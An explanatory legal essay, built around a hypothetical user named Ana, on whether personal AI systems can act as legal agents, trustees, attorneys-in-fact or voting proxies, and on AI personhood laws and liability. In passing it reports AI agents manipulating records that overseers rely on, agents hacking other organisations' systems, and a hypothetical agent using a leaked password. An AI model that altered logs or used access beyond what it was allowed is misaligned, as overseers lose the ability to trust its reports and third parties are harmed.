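Adrian McCullagh reaches a similar conclusion from British and Australian law as well as American. According to his abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *McCullagh on Silicon Agents* (2026), AI systems lack legal personality and so cannot give legal assent, take on fiduciary obligations, hold property or act as trustees. A trustee typically owns the trust's assets and manages them for somebody else's benefit. So Ana couldn't make her AI the trustee of money she leaves for her nephew, but a human trustee could use the AI to compare investments.

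The civil-law mandate appears to lead to the same result. In Quebec, a mandate is a contract that the mandatary must accept. An AI with no legal personality can't be a party to a contract, so nobody breaches a mandate when the AI fails to pay a bill. If Ana tells her AI to deal with her post for a year and calls that a mandate, under Quebec law it would probably be only a setting in a program she uses.

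### Powers of attorney

For a year abroad, Ana might give her cousin a power of attorney, a document that authorises someone to act for her. Many American states have adopted a model law on the subject. In Michigan's version, the Michigan Legislature's *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* (2023), an agent is "a person granted authority to act for a principal". "Person" covers individuals, corporations, limited liability companies and "any other legal or commercial entity", a broad list that has no obvious place for software. (The Act leaves out proxies for voting in companies and other entities, which have their own rules.)

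Unless the document provides otherwise, an agent accepts the role under the Act just by starting to use the authority, so Ana's AI would meet that requirement by paying its first bill. The agent must then follow the principal's reasonable expectations as far as it knows them, and otherwise act in her best interest. It must also act in good faith, stay within the authority granted and keep reasonable records. Ana can't waive any of these duties in the document, but she can change the default duties of loyalty, avoiding conflicts of interest and taking a prudent person's care. An AI might well keep better records than the cousin, but the Act makes agents liable for breaching their duties, and an AI can't bear that liability.

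A durable power of attorney also stays in force if the principal becomes incapacitated, which in Michigan includes being missing, in prison, or outside the United States and unable to return. If Ana went missing while traveling, her cousin could keep managing her affairs and would still owe her those duties. Her AI might keep paying bills too, but only because it still had her passwords.

Florida is stricter. The Florida Statutes' *Qualifications of agent; execution of power of attorney* (2024) requires the agent to be a natural person aged 18 or over, or a financial institution with trust powers and a place of business in the state. This excludes software and almost every company that might run it. In Michigan, Ana could probably name the company behind her AI as her agent, if the company agreed. The company would then owe her the duties and use the AI as its tool. This may be the closest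 that current law comes to letting an AI hold a power of attorney, though a technology firm has little reason to agree to it.

### The case for recognising AI agents

Samir Chopra and Laurence White made the best-known proposal for treating software as a legal agent in *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011). In their view, the law could do this without first making the software a legal person. The concept of authority would then give courts a principled way to decide which contracts should bind the user. Ana would have to honour an ordinary one-year contract, but perhaps not one for a factory's worth of electricity. But if a contract isn't binding because the AI exceeded its authority, the supplier can't recover anything from the AI.

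Personhood could fill the gap by giving the AI assets to lose. An AI that needs money or computing power to pursue its goals would have a reason to obey a court that could take them away. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, expect companies to build AI systems as capable as humans, whose goals will by default differ from ours, and fear that the resulting conflict could turn violent. They propose giving such systems basic private-law rights, which they treat as a prerequisite for any further regulation of those systems. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) describes these as rights to own property and make contracts, so that the legal system can hold the AI to account.

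That argument fits an independent AI with its own goals better than it fits Ana's, because a personal AI is supposed to have no aims except hers. Any money in its name would presumably come from her or from the company that runs it, so a fine would fall on one of them. Ana could get much the same protection from compulsory insurance or a deposit, without the law creating a new kind of person. And if her AI cared about its own bank balance, she would have to wonder whether it chose the tariff best for her or the one least likely to get it fined. Human agents have the same conflict, which is one reason agency law requires them to be loyal. AI Frontiers concedes that the overall effect of personhood on AI behaviour is unclear.

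A middle position treats personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that lawmakers can assign separately. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) suggests that, for AI contracting, a society could create an "individual" that it can sanction, without settling deeper questions about what the AI is. This entity could hold a deposit and appear in court, but it wouldn't need the right to marry or vote.

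The usual objection is that penalties only work on humans, and nobody can jail an AI. Companies are persons, but *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that their legal responsibility remains tied to identifiable people, who suffer when the company breaks the law. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) distinguishes natural persons from the corporate persons that a state creates. A state can dissolve a corporation, so an AI in corporate form would have a built-in off-switch. An AI legally recognized as a natural person would be much harder to shut down. People who argue about "AI personhood" often mean only one of these kinds, and several state bills rule out both.

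### Laws and bills on AI personhood in December 2026

Four American states have banned legal personhood for AI: Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023, Utah in 2024 and Tennessee in 2026. By AI Frontiers' count, legislators in 12 states have introduced such measures since 2022. The earliest law, Idaho's, also covered animals, inanimate objects and the environment, and the public debate was mostly about those rather than AI. *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*, by Tony Rost in The Regulatory Review, reports that the bills in Washington, South Carolina and Missouri share a list of 11 excluded categories, with definitions copied from Utah's law. Washington's bill came three months after voters in Everett gave legal rights to a river.

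The sponsors of Tennessee's bill had AI in mind. In the Tennessee House GOP's *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026), they cited companies that had appointed robots as chief executives, candidates who had tried to run chatbots for public office, and deaths linked to AI companions. The Tennessee General Assembly's *Tennessee Senate Bill SB0837* (2025) originally redefined several terms. According to LegiList's *SB 837*, the Senate cut the bill down in April 2026 to a single provision, that "person" in the state's code does not include artificial intelligence, algorithms, software, hardware or machines. FastDemocracy records it as Public Chapter 781. The law firm Orrick dates the law from 23 April, although its summary still lists the wider exclusions.

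These laws have little immediate effect, because AI systems weren't legal persons anyway. Their main effect, as AI Frontiers argues, is to stop judges from recognising AI personhood in future cases, a possibility that Powell saw in the words "at present". Tennessee's law may not rule this out completely, since it defines a word in the state's statutes and agency is largely judge-made law, but a Tennessee judge would need a good reason to use the word differently.

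Ohio's proposal goes much further. Under the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, as introduced, no AI could be a person, own property, marry or bear liability. An AI also couldn't serve as an officer, director or manager of any company or other legal entity, and any such appointment would be void. If Ana's cooperative were in Ohio, it couldn't make an AI its treasurer, although a human treasurer could use one to do the accounts. The owner or user who employed the AI would be responsible for harm, and developers could be liable for defects. In September 2026, AI Frontiers did not count Ohio among the states with enacted laws. Oklahoma's House had passed its own bill by 94 votes to 2 in March.

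The sponsor of Oklahoma's ban said he wanted to keep companies from shifting "accidents onto the AI", an argument that bears directly on personal AI. If Ana's AI could be liable, the firm that built it might tell her to sue the AI, which would have no money. Other supporters of the bans fear that AI systems could use property and contract rights to gain wealth and power, or that a company could copy an AI a million times and claim a vote for each copy. AI Frontiers takes these risks seriously but would rather ban dangerous rights one at a time, such as voting or access to bank accounts.

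Much of the public dispute is about consciousness instead. Ohio's sponsor relies on the doctrine that only humans bear the image of God, while Rost cites a survey in which AI researchers gave a median chance of 25 to 30 per cent that AI will have some form of inner experience within a decade. Consciousness has almost no bearing on agency, since companies act as agents and nobody thinks they feel anything. Rost's practical complaint that none of the laws expires or requires a review is more persuasive. A ten-year limit would keep the ban in place for now but force legislators to reconsider it. The Nonhuman Rights Project is also challenging Utah's law in court, claiming that it violates the separation of powers.

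### Companies with an AI in charge

Someone who wants an AI to have legal powers can also put it in charge of a company. The company is the legal person, and the AI makes its decisions. Powell describes law professor Shawn Bayern's version, in which a program controls a limited liability company with no members. This version depends on gaps in state company law that legislatures could easily close.

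Delaware, the most popular American state for registering companies, may deliberately allow AI agents to run them. A draft law there would create the "Artificial Intelligence Company". Fasken's *Delaware Takes Steps Towards The "AI Corporation"* (2026) explains that such a company could make contracts, own property and go to court in its own name, with no directors, executives or employees. It would need an AI agent as its manager and a member, roughly an owner, who could be a human or another company. The member would put in capital and have limited liability, except in cases such as fraud or too little capital. The draft had not been introduced when Quinn (2026) wrote *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* on 19 November, and the legislature returns in January 2027.

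The companies would operate in a sandbox, a supervised trial that lasts 30 months, with most individual tests limited to 24 months. A committee of state officials would decide which companies to admit, and none could engage in banking. Each company would need minimum capital and would have to tell prospective business partners that they were dealing with an autonomous entity. Its AI would check every planned activity against limits built into its software and keep a detailed log for review.

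Supporters argue that AI-run commerce is coming anyway, and that Delaware should study it before it moves offshore. Critics see no need for AI to operate outside companies that humans run. They point out that directors fear prison and disgrace as well as lawsuits, and that prison and disgrace would not deter an AI manager. Critics also doubt that regulators can rely on logs that the AI may be able to alter, Fasken reports, after recent incidents in which AI agents manipulated records. Outsiders would have trouble checking the records too, because the draft exempts many of them from Delaware's freedom of information law. Delaware also has a financial motive, since company fees and taxes bring in about a third of the state's revenue.

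Daily Maverick's *The vexed spectre of awarding legal personhood to AI* (2026) reports that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, sent Congress a draft bill for a "non-human corporation" that AI agents would own and run, with human shareholders optional. The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that this would give AI a master key to the financial and political system and leave no human to hold accountable. Milei replied that personhood would make such entities easier to govern, because the authorities could fine them, seize their assets or dissolve them. Both have a point, but the threat of dissolving a company deters only those who would mind losing it. According to Shruti Rajagopalan in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), the law could find and replace a human officeholder in every earlier case of nonhuman personality.

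| Place | Measure | Status | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho, North Dakota, Utah | Bans on nonhuman personhood | Enacted in 2022, 2023 and 2024 | Deny legal personhood to AI |
| Tennessee | SB 837 | Enacted in April 2026 | Excludes AI and software from "person" in the state code |
| Ohio | HB 469 | Bill; not among the enacted laws in September 2026 | Would also bar AI property and AI officers, directors and managers |
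| Delaware | Artificial Intelligence Company | Draft; not introduced by 19 November 2026 | Would allow a company with an AI manager and a human or corporate member |
| Argentina | Non-human corporation | Draft bill sent to Congress, as reported in June 2026 | Would allow companies that AI agents own and run |

The personhood bans wouldn't necessarily stop these companies. AI Frontiers notes that the enacted laws do not address whether something other than a person can run a corporation. Ohio's bill would address this, and it could conflict with Delaware's, because American courts usually leave a company's internal organisation to the state that registered it.

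Delaware's company would also nearly pass the Restatement's test. It would be a legal person with its own assets, it could agree to act for Ana, and it could owe her an agent's duties. If the draft became law and the sandbox committee allowed this line of business, Ana could perhaps name such a company in a Michigan power of attorney, although Florida law would still not allow it. If the company's AI then sold her car for half its value, she could sue the company, but she could recover no more than its assets and any insurance unless one of the exceptions made its member liable. If her cousin had sold the car instead, she could at least ask the person who made the decision what had happened and expect an answer.

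## If the AI is not a legal agent, who answers for what it does?

Ana's personal AI can't be her legal agent, but its acts can still bind her because the law treats them as her own. Legislators wrote the main American rule on this long before language models existed.

### How a program's act becomes a person's act

Every American state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The model text, the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), uses the term "electronic agent" for a program that someone uses to start an action or respond to a message without human review. Despite the name, the drafters class such a program as a tool. They reason that whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for the results, since the tool has "no independent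 volition of its own".

Section 9 of the Act attributes an electronic record or signature to a person if it was that person's act, and the official comment counts the acts of the person's electronic agent as the person's own. Under the comment, a purchase order is the buyer's whether she types her own name, an employee types it with her permission, or her computer issues the order by itself because stock levels have met conditions she programmed.

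Minnesota's version of Section 14, *325L.14 Automated Transactions*, allows two electronic agents to form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents were doing or looked at the terms. An electronic agent can also form a contract with a human.

The Act removes only the objection that a machine, rather than a person, agreed to the contract. Courts still apply the rest of contract law to decide whether the terms are fair or whether somebody committed fraud. The Act's drafters assumed that software could act only within its preset programming. But they foresaw that artificial intelligence might one day let programs act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and they left courts free to read the definition accordingly. The natural reading is that the rule should extend to learning systems, though a court could also take the remark as permission to treat such systems differently.

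The *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2025), from the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL), gives a clearer answer, though it is a template that has no force until a country enacts it. It expressly covers systems that may respond differently to the same input, as language models often do. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for deciding whose act an output is, that procedure governs. Otherwise the output counts as the act of the person who uses the system to produce it. This holds even if that person doesn't know about the system's individual operations, and an unexpected result does not by itself change it. Two reporters for the European Law Institute, Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026), are working with UNCITRAL to draft standard terms for businesses, in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*.

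It may be unclear who is using a system, such as when it runs on somebody else's platform. UNCITRAL's guide suggests asking who deployed it, who controlled its settings and who benefited from the act. If the company behind Ana's AI steers her towards an electricity supplier that pays it commission, the company also has some control and benefits from the act. Ana probably still has the strongest link to the contract, because the electricity is for her own home.

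UNCITRAL keeps attribution separate from liability, so attributing the AI's acceptance to Ana does not settle whether she must pay. If the supplier lied about its prices, for example, the acceptance is still hers, but she may be able to cancel the contract.

A Canadian tribunal used similar reasoning in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The airline's chatbot had told a bereaved passenger that he could claim a reduced fare after travelling, which the airline's policy did not allow. According to Mondaq, the tribunal rejected the idea that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. It held the company responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot. The case was a small claim about misleading information, and the chatbot had not made a contract, but companies will be tempted to try the same defence again. A California statute, AB 316, has barred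 a version of it since January 2026. A defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

### When the company behind the software may be an agent

Attribution protects Ana's supplier, but it doesn't settle whether the company behind her AI must also answer to her. *Mobley v. Workday*, a case in a federal court in California, suggests one way such a company might have to answer for its software. Workday sells employers software that screens job applicants. Derek Mobley, who says employers using it rejected him many times, sued Workday for discrimination, although Workday was not one of those employers. The court let claims go forward on the theory that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent.

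Workday is a company, so it can owe duties and pay damages. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) describes the theory as applying to the vendor. On that reading, *Mobley* is compatible with the rule that only persons can be agents, because employers handed part of their hiring to another company, which did the work with software. Mondaq describes the court at one point as treating the AI tools themselves as the employer's agent, which would be a much bigger step, but the defendant is Workday. The ruling came early in the case, before any finding on whether Workday had discriminated, and it concerns discrimination statutes, where "agent" need not mean what it means in contract law.

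The case still matters to someone in Ana's position because it suggests that a company can sell software and also act as its customer's agent. A firm that licenses a program for her to configure looks like a toolmaker, but one that offers to find, sign and manage her energy contracts looks more like a broker, who may owe her loyalty.

A draft federal law would make that duty explicit for some systems. Goodman's *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (2026) describes Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, which would let consumers appoint software agents of their choice to deal with large online platforms. The consumer's permission would have to be limited in scope and revocable, and the agents would owe fiduciary duties to their users. Software can't owe duties under current law, so the company that provides it would presumably have to owe them instead. CBS News' *Consumers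 need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says* reports that Warner published the draft in June 2026 to collect comments before introducing a bill.

### Ana's electricity contract in three versions

Suppose Ana tells her AI to find a one-year electricity contract at no more than €90 a month, and to sign it without asking her.

**The AI follows her instructions.** It finds a contract at €82 and accepts while Ana is on a plane. The contract binds her even though she never read it. If another supplier offers €74 the next day, she has the same bad luck as anyone who buys too early. If the AI had instead passed over a €74 offer because its maker had a deal with the first supplier, Ana would have a complaint against the maker. The first supplier would still keep its contract if it didn't know the AI had passed over the cheaper offer for that reason.

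**The AI misreads the offer.** The supplier's page advertises €79 a month for three months and €118 a month after that. The AI assumes the €79 rate lasts all year and signs. Ana will pay €1,299 over the year instead of the €948 the AI expected, which is also more than the €1,080 her limit allowed.

In the United States, section 10 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act lets an individual undo an error she makes while dealing with someone else's electronic agent if it gave her no chance to correct the error. She must also report the error promptly, return what she received and not have benefited from it. Ana could use this rule if she had ticked the wrong box on the supplier's website herself. But the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws treats an error by an electronic agent as a system error and generally leaves it to the ordinary law of mistake. So Ana loses this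 protection when her software ticks the wrong box for her.

Under the ordinary law of mistake, American courts seldom release someone from a contract merely because she misunderstood it. Her case is much better if the other side had reason to know about the mistake. A great deal would therefore depend on the supplier's page. If it showed the €118 as clearly as the €79, the supplier had no reason to suspect anything. If it hid the increase in a format that it knew shopping software skips, Ana would have a good argument. (In the European Union she may have an easier way out, since consumers can usually withdraw from a contract made online within 14 days.)

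UNCITRAL offers countries an optional rule for unexpected acts. It would stop the supplier from relying on the AI's acceptance if Ana could not reasonably have expected that acceptance and the supplier knew, or should have known, that she didn't expect it. The first condition may become harder to meet as people learn how often language models misread things, because a well-known kind of error is difficult to call unexpected.

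Ana set a limit of €90 a month, but the AI signs at €130. The law already treats the acceptance as Ana's own, so a limit that exists only in the AI's settings probably gives her little protection against a supplier that never saw it.

A cap at the bank is better, but it only stops the payment. If the bank refuses to pay €130, the contract still stands, and Ana may receive a reminder with a late fee a month later. The cap protects her best when the supplier's system can read it before the contract is made, because the supplier could then hardly claim that it had no reason to suspect a mistake.

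Ana's response when she finds out also matters. Under the doctrine of ratification in agency law, a principal who knowingly accepts the benefits of an unauthorised act may be treated as having approved it. Ana's AI isn't her legal agent, but a court would probably treat her similarly if she read the first bill, kept paying for five months and only then objected.

A human agent who overspent would owe Ana the extra €40 a month. With an AI, she would have to seek the money from the company behind it, by arguing that the company broke its terms, was negligent or sold her a defective product. UNCITRAL leaves all these claims to other law. Bringing such a claim could easily cost more than the €480 at stake.

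### What a signed payment mandate proves

Technology and payment firms have begun to put spending limits in messages that a seller can check. Google calls these messages mandates in its Agent Payments Protocol, which it announced in September 2025. At launch, the protocol had an intent mandate, in which a user sets conditions for a purchase she won't be there to watch, and a cart mandate, in which she approves a specific basket and its price. In the terms of Ana's case, the intent mandate is a standing mandate with bounds, and the cart mandate is one approved act.

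The mandates rely on digital signatures. Ana's phone computes a short fingerprint of the mandate's text and signs that fingerprint with her private key, which is a secret number. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature against the text. If someone changes €90 to €130, the fingerprint changes and the check fails.

A valid signature is therefore good evidence that someone with access to Ana's key approved this exact text. It is weaker evidence that Ana approved it, since a thief or a child could have used her unlocked phone. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a security procedure can help show whose act a record was, but the procedure's strength affects only how much weight the evidence deserves.

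The signature also can't show that the AI bought the right thing. In the case of the misread offer, a seller's computer might compare the first month's price of €79 with Ana's limit of €90 and accept the sale. The seller would then have full proof of authorisation for a contract Ana would never have wanted. The signature doesn't show that Ana understood what she approved either. Calling the file a mandate also doesn't make the AI a mandatary.

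Sellers and banks want proof that the customer agreed, but a mandate may help Ana just as much. If the supplier received a mandate with a limit of €90 and still sold her a contract at €130, the signed mandate shows that the supplier had been told about the limit. She should keep a copy where her AI can't edit it.

### The accountability argument for advice-only limits

In every version of Ana's contract so far, someone has had to pay, even though no person chose the tariff. Many people feel that having someone pay isn't enough, and that a person should have made the decision. They often quote a slide attributed to IBM: "A computer can never be held accountable", so a computer "must never make a management decision".

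People usually date the slide to a 1979 IBM training course, but its origins are unclear. In a 2025 blog post, the programmer Simon Willison traced the image to a 2017 tweet by someone who had found the page among their father's work papers. A flood reportedly destroyed the papers later, and IBM's archivists could not find a copy when another researcher asked. The slide may well be genuine, since local IBM offices apparently made their own training material. But there is no good evidence that it was ever company policy, so its argument can't rely on IBM's authority.

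It can be set out in three steps:

1. A consequential decision needs someone who can explain it and bear the consequences.
2. An AI can do neither.
3. So a person must make the decision.

Step 2 is mostly right. Ana's AI can explain why it chose the €82 tariff, but that explanation is more output from the same model and may not describe what actually led to the choice. People misreport their reasons too, but a court can question Ana's cousin under oath and punish a lie. The AI itself has nothing a court could take away, though a company like the one in Delaware's draft law would have some money.

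The bigger problem is that the move to step 3 assumes whoever answers for a decision must also have made it. People often answer for things they didn't do themselves. A restaurant owner, for example, answers for a meal she didn't cook. Ana could answer for her AI in much the same way. She selected it, set its limits and chose to let it decide, and a neighbour could reasonably ask her to defend each of those choices. Steps 1 and 2 therefore show that some person must be answerable, but not that this person must make the final decision every time.

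In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argues that it is fair to hold people responsible for a machine only if they can predict and control what it does. Neither the manufacturer nor the operator can fully predict or control a machine that learns from experience, so it may cause harm for which nobody meets the usual conditions of responsibility. Matthias doesn't expect society to give up such machines, so he thinks it will have to face this gap.

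The size of the gap depends on what people want from the person responsible. If they want money, there is hardly a gap, because the law can make Ana pay without finding her at fault, as it does when it attributes the AI's contract to her. If they want someone to blame, the gap is partial. Ana can fairly be blamed for setting no limits, because she knew that AI systems make mistakes and let hers sign anyway. But it would be harsh to blame her for one misreading that neither she nor the maker could have foreseen.

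The gap is widest when people want reasons. A job applicant may care less about compensation than about why the employer turned him down, but the employer can't tell him if it knows only that the software gave him a low score. A cooperative's treasurer who let an AI pick the roofer has the same problem. She can explain why she trusted the AI, but not why the firm it picked was better than the other two, which is what the members want to know.

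The accountability argument is therefore fairly weak for Ana's electricity contract, because she bears most of the loss herself and the supplier needs only her money. The argument is much stronger for decisions about other people who can reasonably demand an explanation. Even then, it doesn't support limiting the AI to advice unless the person who takes the final step has her own reasons to give. If she approves whatever the AI recommends, she can't explain the decision any better than if she had delegated it.

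### When the person who approves takes the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human may take the blame for something they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology and its makers. Elish compares this person to the crumple zone of a car, the part that collapses in a crash to protect the passengers.

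One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots suddenly had to fly the plane by hand at high altitude with confusing information, and they made serious errors. Elish does not deny those errors, but she argues that blaming the crash on pilot error leaves out how automation had shaped the pilots' skills and then returned control to them at the worst moment.

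Suppose a housing company has an AI that drafts decisions on tenants' repair requests, and an employee must approve each one. She gets 200 a day, with a two-line summary of each, and her manager complains if the queue grows. One day she approves the refusal of a request about a gas smell because the summary described the smell as a "kitchen odour". The company chose the software, the summaries and the pace, but her name is on the refusal, and the company can truthfully tell an inquiry that a human made the final decision.

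Such arrangements may become more common because they suit vendors. Mondaq expects AI vendors to protect themselves by requiring human oversight in their contracts. This could improve safety if it forces customers to give people enough time to check the AI's work. It could also just ensure that there is always an employee to blame instead of the vendor. The contract wording might be identical in both cases, but the number of items each person must approve in an hour could help distinguish them.

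Elish's argument counts against badly designed advice-only limits, not against all of them. The employee with 200 requests could make real decisions if there were only 20, with full documents and permission to say no. Whether people in practice pay attention to what they approve is a separate question. But anyone who demands a human decision for the sake of accountability should object when the human lacks the time, information or authority to make one.

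### An officeholder the law can find

Shruti Rajagopalan focuses on the institution rather than the individual decision. In the abstract that Marginal Revolution reproduces, she argues that legal personhood for AI is neither necessary nor sufficient, and that the law should concentrate on enforcement. Earlier nonhuman legal persons, such as Roman associations, Hindu idols and rivers, had human officeholders whom the law could question, prosecute and replace. An officeholder doesn't need to approve every act. If the manager of a temple's land leaves rent collection to a clerk, a court can still summon the manager when a tenant complains.

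An AI agent may have nobody to answer for what it does. Rajagopalan divides agents into those that one firm both builds and deploys, those whose developer and deployer are separate but known, and those with no identifiable developer or deployer. She tests five liability doctrines, including agency law and negligence, against each group. All five fail for the last group because there is nobody identifiable to hold liable.

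Ana's AI is far from that worst case, because her supplier knows her name and address and she knows which company she pays for the service. An agent that an anonymous person runs on a rented server and pays for with cryptocurrency might be close to it. An advice-only rule would help little there, since someone hiding from the law is unlikely to obey a rule about approving each step.

Rajagopalan borrows her remedy from the rules for aircraft, ships, drones and other vehicles. It has six layers: registration, identification, verification, financial responsibility, traceability over the system's life, and suspension. A victim could find out who was behind an agent and recover money from them, and the authorities could take the agent out of service. None of the six layers requires a human to approve each contract.

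Her scheme meets the demands for payment and control better than an approval button does. It does less for people who want reasons, because the registered owner of an AI may know no more about a particular decision than they do. Companies might also fill the office in name only. A firm could pay a junior employee to be the registered officeholder, and he would then be a moral crumple zone, blamed for a system he had little control over. The law would have to require that whoever holds the office can inspect the system and stop it.

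### A Senate bill and the suppliers' terms

On 1 October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. It concerns hacking, so it wouldn't change who pays for Ana's electricity. It follows a series of incidents in which AI agents broke into other organisations' systems. OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents compromised parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Dickinson Wright explains that existing law struggles with such cases because hacking statutes generally require that someone acted knowingly or intentionally, and a company may not have known what its agent was doing. Matthias's gap is now a practical problem for prosecutors.

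Under the bill described in MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, operators would be liable if they knowingly ran an AI agent that recklessly caused hacking damage. Developers would face civil and criminal liability if they failed to put reasonable safeguards in place when they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could sue to stop violations.

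MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* quotes Hawley's own account of the plan, in which companies would be liable for designing agents recklessly and users for deploying them recklessly. This makes more sense than speaking of software acting recklessly, because recklessness normally means that a person ignored a known risk. Under this version, Ana would probably not be liable if she asked her AI to compare tariffs and it used a leaked password to look inside a supplier's database. She might be liable if she knew it had done the same thing last month and used it again anyway.

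The bill had not passed when Dickinson Wright wrote about it on 9 November, and MeriTalk's report does not make clear whether the senators had formally introduced it or only announced it. It will lapse if it has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If the bill lapses, the two senators would have to introduce a new one, with Murphy in the majority and Hawley in the minority.

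Some suppliers are instead trying to shift responsibility to their customers. Dickinson Wright reports that one of the biggest AI developers has updated its commercial terms to make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. Such a clause can settle whether the supplier or the customer pays, but outsiders never agreed to it. Mondaq notes that these terms don't bind consumers or regulators, and that courts may be sceptical of a disclaimer by a company that designed or controlled the AI.

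Suppose Ana's cooperative buys an AI service to chase late payments, and the AI wrongly reports her to a credit agency. She can still bring a claim against the cooperative, and perhaps against the supplier. But if the cooperative has to compensate her, the clause may stop it from recovering the money from the company that built the AI. A large firm might have negotiated an indemnity, a promise by the supplier to cover such losses, but a cooperative of 41 households probably just clicked "accept", so its members, including Ana, will share the cost.

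## May an AI cast a person's vote?

When Ana's AI signs an electricity contract, the law treats the signature as hers. A vote submitted with her login would look like hers too, but voting rules usually specify who must cast a vote as well as whose vote it is. General elections do not allow AI delegates, shareholders' meetings allow them to a limited extent, and many blockchain organisations have no way to exclude them.

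### Public elections

Germany's *Federal Elections Act* requires each voter to vote only once and personally, and forbids voting by proxy. If Ana lived in Germany and was abroad on election day, she could send a postal ballot, but neither her cousin nor her AI could vote for her.

In Great Britain, an elector votes in person unless the official list shows her as a postal or proxy voter, according to *Postal and proxy voting* in Erskine May, the standard guide to parliamentary practice. The *Representation of the People Act 2000* lets "any person" serve as a proxy, provided they are on the electoral register or about to join it, are old enough to vote, and have no legal incapacity to do so. Neither software nor a company can register, so Ana couldn't appoint her AI or the firm behind it as her proxy.

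The Act also limits how many people one proxy can vote for. In a parliamentary election the maximum is four, and no more than two of these can be ordinary voters at home. The others must be overseas voters or people such as soldiers who have registered as service voters. Even if Parliament let software act as a proxy, this cap would be hard to apply, because one AI service might vote for a million customers. Parliament would have to decide whether to count the service as one proxy or as a separate proxy for each customer.

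Ana keeps some control over a human proxy. Torridge District Council's *How to vote as someone's proxy* explains that the person who appoints a proxy tells them how to vote. Ana can also cancel the appointment, and according to the explanatory notes to the *Representation of the People Act 2000*, she can still vote herself if she reaches the polling station before the proxy does.

French election law uses the terms of the civil-law mandate, calling the voter the *mandant* and the proxy the *mandataire*. The Ministère de l'Intérieur's *Instruction relative au vote par procuration* (2026) lets any elector appoint a proxy without giving a reason, for one round of voting or for up to a year. But the proxy must be an elector eligible to vote in the same election, and can normally hold only one proxy drawn up in France.

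Jean Bardet, a member of parliament, raised the case of couples of different nationalities in his written question *vote par procuration*. A German husband could not vote for his French wife in the 2005 national referendum because he had no vote in it himself. The ministry replied that year that proxy voting departs from the constitutional principle that a vote is secret and personal, so the law has to control it closely to prevent fraud. An AI program has no vote either, so it could not act as a proxy under the same rule.

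France also bars some electors from acting as proxies. An adult under guardianship may vote and may appoint a proxy, but she may not choose her professional guardian or the staff of the home that looks after her. Breaking this rule can lead to two years in prison. The rule seems meant to stop people with power over a voter from using it to take her vote. A company that reads Ana's letters and can pay her bills also has a fair amount of power over her.

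None of these rules controls how anyone decides how to vote. Ana may copy her AI's recommendations onto her ballot paper, and a British proxy told to "use your judgement" may ask a chatbot.

### Company meetings and boards

Company law is less strict about who may cast a shareholder's vote. Under the United Kingdom's Companies Act 2006, a shareholder may appoint another person to attend, speak and vote for her, and the proxy must follow her instructions. Delaware has a similar rule, but the appointment lapses after three years unless it specifies a longer period. The proxy does not have to be a shareholder and may be a company. The firm behind Ana's AI could therefore be her proxy if it agreed, but the AI could not, because it isn't a person.

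Most small shareholders don't choose who votes for them. They tick boxes on a form or a broker's website, and this appoints the chair of the meeting or another nominee to vote as indicated. If Ana gives her AI her login, it can tick the boxes, and the company will probably never find out. The nominee, a legal person, then casts the vote the AI chose.

*Robert's Rules of Order*, the standard American manual on running meetings, advises ordinary associations against proxies because membership is personal and a member can't transfer it. That reason doesn't apply to companies, where a shareholder can sell her shares, so it makes sense that she can also hand over the votes that come with them. Ana's cooperative falls in between, because a household can sell its flat but the members also have to live together in one building. The cooperative's own rules will have to settle whether a proxy must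 be a member.

Suppose the shareholders of Ana's listed company elect her to its board. She now holds power for the company's benefit and not her own, and the Companies Act requires her to exercise independent judgment. In Delaware, every director must be a natural person, and the courts have long refused to let directors vote by proxy. A board meeting gives directors the chance to question the managers and one another before they decide, which achieves little if someone outside the room has already fixed the votes. (British companies can let a director appoint an alternate to stand in for her, but the alternate is a person who takes on a director's duties.)

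Directors may still take advice. Ana could ask her AI to look for weak points in the finance chief's forecasts. But if she always voted as it recommended without considering the matter herself, she would arguably breach the duty of independent judgment, even though she cast each vote herself.

### When a key is all that counts

On a blockchain, whoever has the right key can usually vote. Xia, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Toward Web 4.0*, a survey of AI agents and blockchains, that a single private key controls the most common type of account on Ethereum. The network can't detect whether the account's owner, another person or a program used the key, so an AI that has it can vote in a DAO even if the members' written rules forbid it.

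Members of a DAO could try to cap the share of votes that AI agents control, but Xia and colleagues find no DAO that enforces such a cap. Enforcing one would require distinguishing AI voters from human ones and stopping anyone from voting through many accounts, and no current technical standard can guarantee either.

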